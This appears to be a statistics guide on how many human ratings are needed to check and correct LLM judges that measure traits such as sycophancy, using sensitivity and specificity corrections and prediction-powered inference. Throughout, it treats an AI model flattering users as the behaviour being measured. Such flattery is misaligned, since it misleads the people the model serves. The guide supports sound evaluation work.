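Omar and colleagues found that a replacement test often needs only about 100 rated answers. But a judge can pass the test and still be wrong about how often a model flatters, so the number of ratings researchers need depends on what they want to claim. A few ratings may be enough to show that one model flatters far more than another. Detecting a small change after fine-tuning, or stating how often a model flatters, usually takes many more.

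### Matching the number to the claim

For a simple percentage, such as an agreement rate, researchers can turn the usual interval formula around to find the number of answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the percentage they expect, written as a proportion. These are the results for some typical claims:

| Claim | What people need to rate |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, give or take 10 points | 35 answers |
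| The same, give or take 5 points | About 140 answers |
| The judge catches about 80% of sycophantic answers, give or take 10 points | 62 sycophantic answers, or about 620 random ones if one in ten is sycophantic |
| Fewer than 1% of answers encourage self-harm | About 300 random answers, none of which do |

The last row works differently. If 1% of answers encouraged self-harm, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to test such a limit with a judge by first estimating the judge's error rates from a rated sample, then allowing for them when testing the judge's verdicts on a much larger one.

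These numbers apply to each trait separately. Ten traits would need 1,400 ratings for a margin of 5 points each. If researchers spread 140 ratings over the ten traits, they would have 14 per trait and a margin of about 16 points.

Ratings also give less information when several answers come from the same question. If people rate k answers to each question, and the correlation between ratings of answers to the same question is c, then n ratings give as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent ones. With five answers to each of twenty questions and a correlation of 0.2, 100 ratings are equivalent to about 56 independent ones. Writing more questions is therefore better than collecting more answers to the same ones.

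Ranking models that are far apart takes few ratings, but a judge with high agreement can still get the order wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement could score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. In the worst case, the judge's order is guaranteed to be right only if the true gap is more than 20 points, however many answers the judge scores.

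Judges often do better than this worst case. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a small model scored 1,000 prompts and a stronger one labeled 50 of them. Ranking accuracy reached 94%, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything with the stronger model. The labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the result doesn't show that 50 human ratings would be enough to rank models on a trait.

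### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

Researchers who want to state a rate can correct it if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The flagged rate is (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, where Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

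Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 7% of a model's answers as sycophantic before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. The corrected rates are:

- before: (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 2.7%
- after: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 9.3%

The raw rate was too high both times because most answers were honest, so even a low false-alarm rate produced many false alarms. Out of 1,000 answers before fine-tuning, the judge would correctly flag about 21 and wrongly flag about 49.

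The correction makes the change look larger, from 5 points to nearly 7. But it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, which may be untrue if fine-tuning made the model warmer. If the specificity on the fine-tuned model's answers is only 0.90, the second rate becomes:

(0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 2.9%

The rise from 2.7% to 9.3% has almost disappeared. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, and only human ratings of the fine-tuned model's answers can show which figure is right, so people need to rate answers from both models.

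Comparing the two specificities reliably also takes many ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.95 to 0.90, researchers would need ratings of about 435 honest answers from each model. With fewer, they could easily find no significant difference, use the same specificity for both models, and report a rise that didn't happen.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in a test with known answers. Two judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as right or wrong. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate in biology. These are the estimates based on one of the judges, Mistral Large:

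| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead, by an even larger margin than the raw verdicts did. The separate correction avoided a confident mistake, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

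The main reason is that the formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so Mistral could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, and J was higher and did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Sharing error rates between models can therefore be misleading even when their J values do not differ significantly.

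### When the ratings alone do better

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Apart from small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainty like this:

margin = 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁) / (se + sp − 1)

In this formula, f is the flagged rate among n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. People have rated m₁ answers that show the trait and m₀ that don't.

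Suppose the judge has scored 2,000 answers from the fine-tuned model, and people rate a random 200 of them. If the true rate of sycophancy is 9.3%, about 19 of the 200 will be sycophantic, and the margin of error on the corrected rate will be about 4.8 points. If the researchers instead ignored the judge and reported the share of the 200 that people called sycophantic, the margin would be only 4.0 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone.

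Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat the same number of human ratings used alone. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if between 17% and 83% of answers show the trait. None of the seven judges they tried on pairs of chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini, the usual judge in the persona-vector studies, met it on an easier set of comparisons.

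They also give an example in which about 200 ratings produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but 200 won't always be enough for that. In their example, the judge flags 30% of answers and has a specificity of 70%, so false alarms explain all the flags and the corrected rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. If the same judge flagged 50% of answers, the corrected rate would be 33%, and 200 ratings would give an interval about 21 points wide. On real chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues' average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

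The correction still works if the trait is more common among the rated answers than in the full run, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Researchers can therefore fill the rated sample with answers that show the trait, which makes the judge's sensitivity to a rare trait much easier to measure. But blatant examples, such as those from a model organism, would make that sensitivity look too high.

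### Using the judge to stretch a rated sample

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of ratings from the model being tested. It starts with the judge's average over many answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a random sample:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the rated answers

For example, suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers for sycophancy, with an average of 42, and people rate a random sample of 100 of them. On that sample, the judge's average is 41 and the human average is 36, so the judge scores 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 from 42 gives an estimate of 37 for the average human rating across all 2,000 answers.

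This works even if the judge is harsh or lenient, because the rated sample shows by how much. It also works if the judge makes larger mistakes on some answers than on others, since a random sample should contain both kinds of answer in the right proportions.

The savings depend on how much the differences vary. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 25, and the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of the estimate is then:

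√(25²/2,000 + 12²/100) = 1.3

With the 100 human ratings alone, the standard error would be 25/√100 = 2.5. Adding the judge therefore reduces the 95% margin of error from about 4.9 points to 2.6. Without the judge, researchers would need about 357 human ratings to get the same precision. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size and uses it to report how much human work a judge saves.

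Judging more answers soon stops helping much. Even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 1.3 to 1.2, while using 400 ratings instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.8.

To measure a change after fine-tuning, researchers do this for both models and subtract one estimate from the other. With 100 ratings per model and the same standard deviations, the margin on the change is about 3.7 points, and researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a little over 5 points. That is about the average rise in humour that Moskvoretskii and colleagues got from steering. Detecting the 38-point rise they got in impoliteness would take far fewer ratings.

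If the judge's scores are poor, the basic method can be worse than using the ratings alone. An improved version called PPI++ prevents this in large samples by adjusting how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average on the rated answers)

At λ = 1 this is almost the same as the basic method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest standard error, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

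The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity correction. In the fine-tuning example, with 2,000 judged answers and 200 ratings per model, the approximate margins would be:

| Method | Margin on the 9.3% rate | Margin on the 6.7-point rise |
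|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Human ratings alone | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Rating 100 flagged and 100 passed answers | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |

The first three rows use random samples. In the last row, researchers sample separately from the answers the judge flagged and those it passed, then weight each group by its share of the full run. The margins in that row are rough, since people might find only one or two sycophantic answers among the 100 that the judge passed.

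PPI++ and the last method need human ratings for each model. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true lead of 4.8. No method worked well when the judge could hardly recognise Gemma's wrong answers.

### Why a judge can't save more

The savings from prediction-powered inference depend on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that, even with unlimited judged answers, it can multiply the effective number of ratings by at most:

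1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation | 100 ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

For yes-or-no verdicts and random samples, they prove that no other unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can do better unless it also uses information about the individual questions.

The example with standard deviations of 25 and 12 was therefore optimistic. If the judge's scores vary as much as people's do, those figures imply a correlation of about 0.88. Some checks have found correlations this high, but on samples that researchers had chosen to cover the whole scale. At a correlation of 0.6, PPI++ would reduce the standard error only from 2.5 to about 2.0.

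Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if a judge agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than the model passes the test, adding the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human ratings. They were mainly thinking of new models that answer questions more accurately than an older judge can mark the answers.

In trait tests, the result matters for a different reason, which is that the trait may be rare. Suppose 95% of a model's answers contain no flattery and so count as passes. To more than double the value of the human ratings, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 95% of answers. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 95%, so many judges of rare traits may not exceed that level of agreement.

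A judge that usually agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human ratings needed. If 5% of answers are sycophantic and a judge flags a random 5%, it will agree with people 90.5% of the time and get the overall rate exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are sycophantic, so researchers would need as many human ratings as they would without it.

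In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no judges reduced the number of human ratings needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also cite earlier studies in which the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%. The reduction was larger when a judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but still below a factor of two for the strongest models. That is a good reason to keep a trait judge's full score instead of reducing it to "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic" before combining it with human ratings.

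Researchers can reduce the number of human ratings further when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. This may be true of some traits. Blatant flattery, for example, is easy to recognise. Mild flattery is harder to recognise, and it is difficult to compare a model's skill at giving frank advice with a judge's skill at recognising it. Researchers can avoid this comparison by measuring the correlation between automatic and human ratings on their own set of answers.

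### Spending a rating budget

*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends dividing a budget between judge scores and expensive labels so that the labels' share of the spending equals their share of the uncertainty. In its experiment, the 50 labels took up about 44% of the budget but caused about 90% of the uncertainty, so the most precise division would have labelled about 17% of the answers instead of 5%.

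Those labels cost only 16 times as much as the judge's scores, but human ratings could easily cost 1,000 times as much. If everything else stayed the same, the best share would fall to about 2%, because judging extra answers would be almost free. In practice, researchers can run the judge on every answer they have and spend the rest of the budget on human ratings.

Researchers can also choose which answers people rate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method for getting an expensive rating only when it is likely to be worth the cost. In a trait test, researchers might have people rate more of the answers that the judge scored between 30 and 70, where its errors are probably larger. They must then weight each rated answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered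 inference to rankings in which earlier human choices help determine which pair of models people compare next.

A single sensitivity and specificity for all answers can be misleading if the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting groups such as short and long answers separately, then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version of its method for the same problem. For sycophancy, warm and plain answers would be sensible groups, but each group needs its own human ratings.

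### From a pilot to repeat checks

The following procedure combines advice from this and earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points for one trait and two models.

1. Decide what the claim will be and what size of difference would matter. Have people read the questions and the rubric before collecting any answers.
2. Run a pilot in which three people rate about 30 answers. Include at least ten that show the trait and ten that don't, which is the number Lee and colleagues suggest for a first estimate of a judge's error rates. Use the results to fix the rubric and the judge, and to estimate how much the scores and differences vary. Then set these answers aside.
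3. Have three people rate about 100 new answers blind, and run a replacement test. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers for theirs. For a rare trait, add enough trait-showing answers to measure sensitivity. If the judge fails, change it and repeat the check with new answers.
4. Draw a random sample from each model in the comparison, using the pilot to decide how many answers it needs. One or two hundred per model is a reasonable start. One person can rate most of them, with some overlap to check the raters.
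5. Combine the ratings with the judge's scores using PPI++, and resample by question to calculate the interval. If both models answered the same questions, keep their answers together in each resample.
6. Report the raw and corrected results, the number of ratings from each model, and what the interval covers. For yes-or-no verdicts, Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs a lot, make a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better result.
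7. Repeat the check when the judge, rubric, questions or model changes.

With 200 answers per model in step 4, this comes to about 790 ratings, or 13 hours of work at one minute per rating. Researchers could save 100 ratings by drawing the answers for step 3 at random, 50 from each model, and counting them towards step 4.

Repeat checks can be smaller, but they reliably catch only large problems. Suppose a judge used to agree with people 90% of the time, and researchers investigate whenever it disagrees on at least eight of 35 new answers. If the agreement rate hasn't changed, they will get a false alarm only 2% of the time. They will notice a fall to 70% agreement about 87% of the time, but a fall to 80% only about 40% of the time. If the judge passes a small check, researchers can justify still using it to measure large differences between models, but to claim a small change they still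 need a full set of ratings from the new model.
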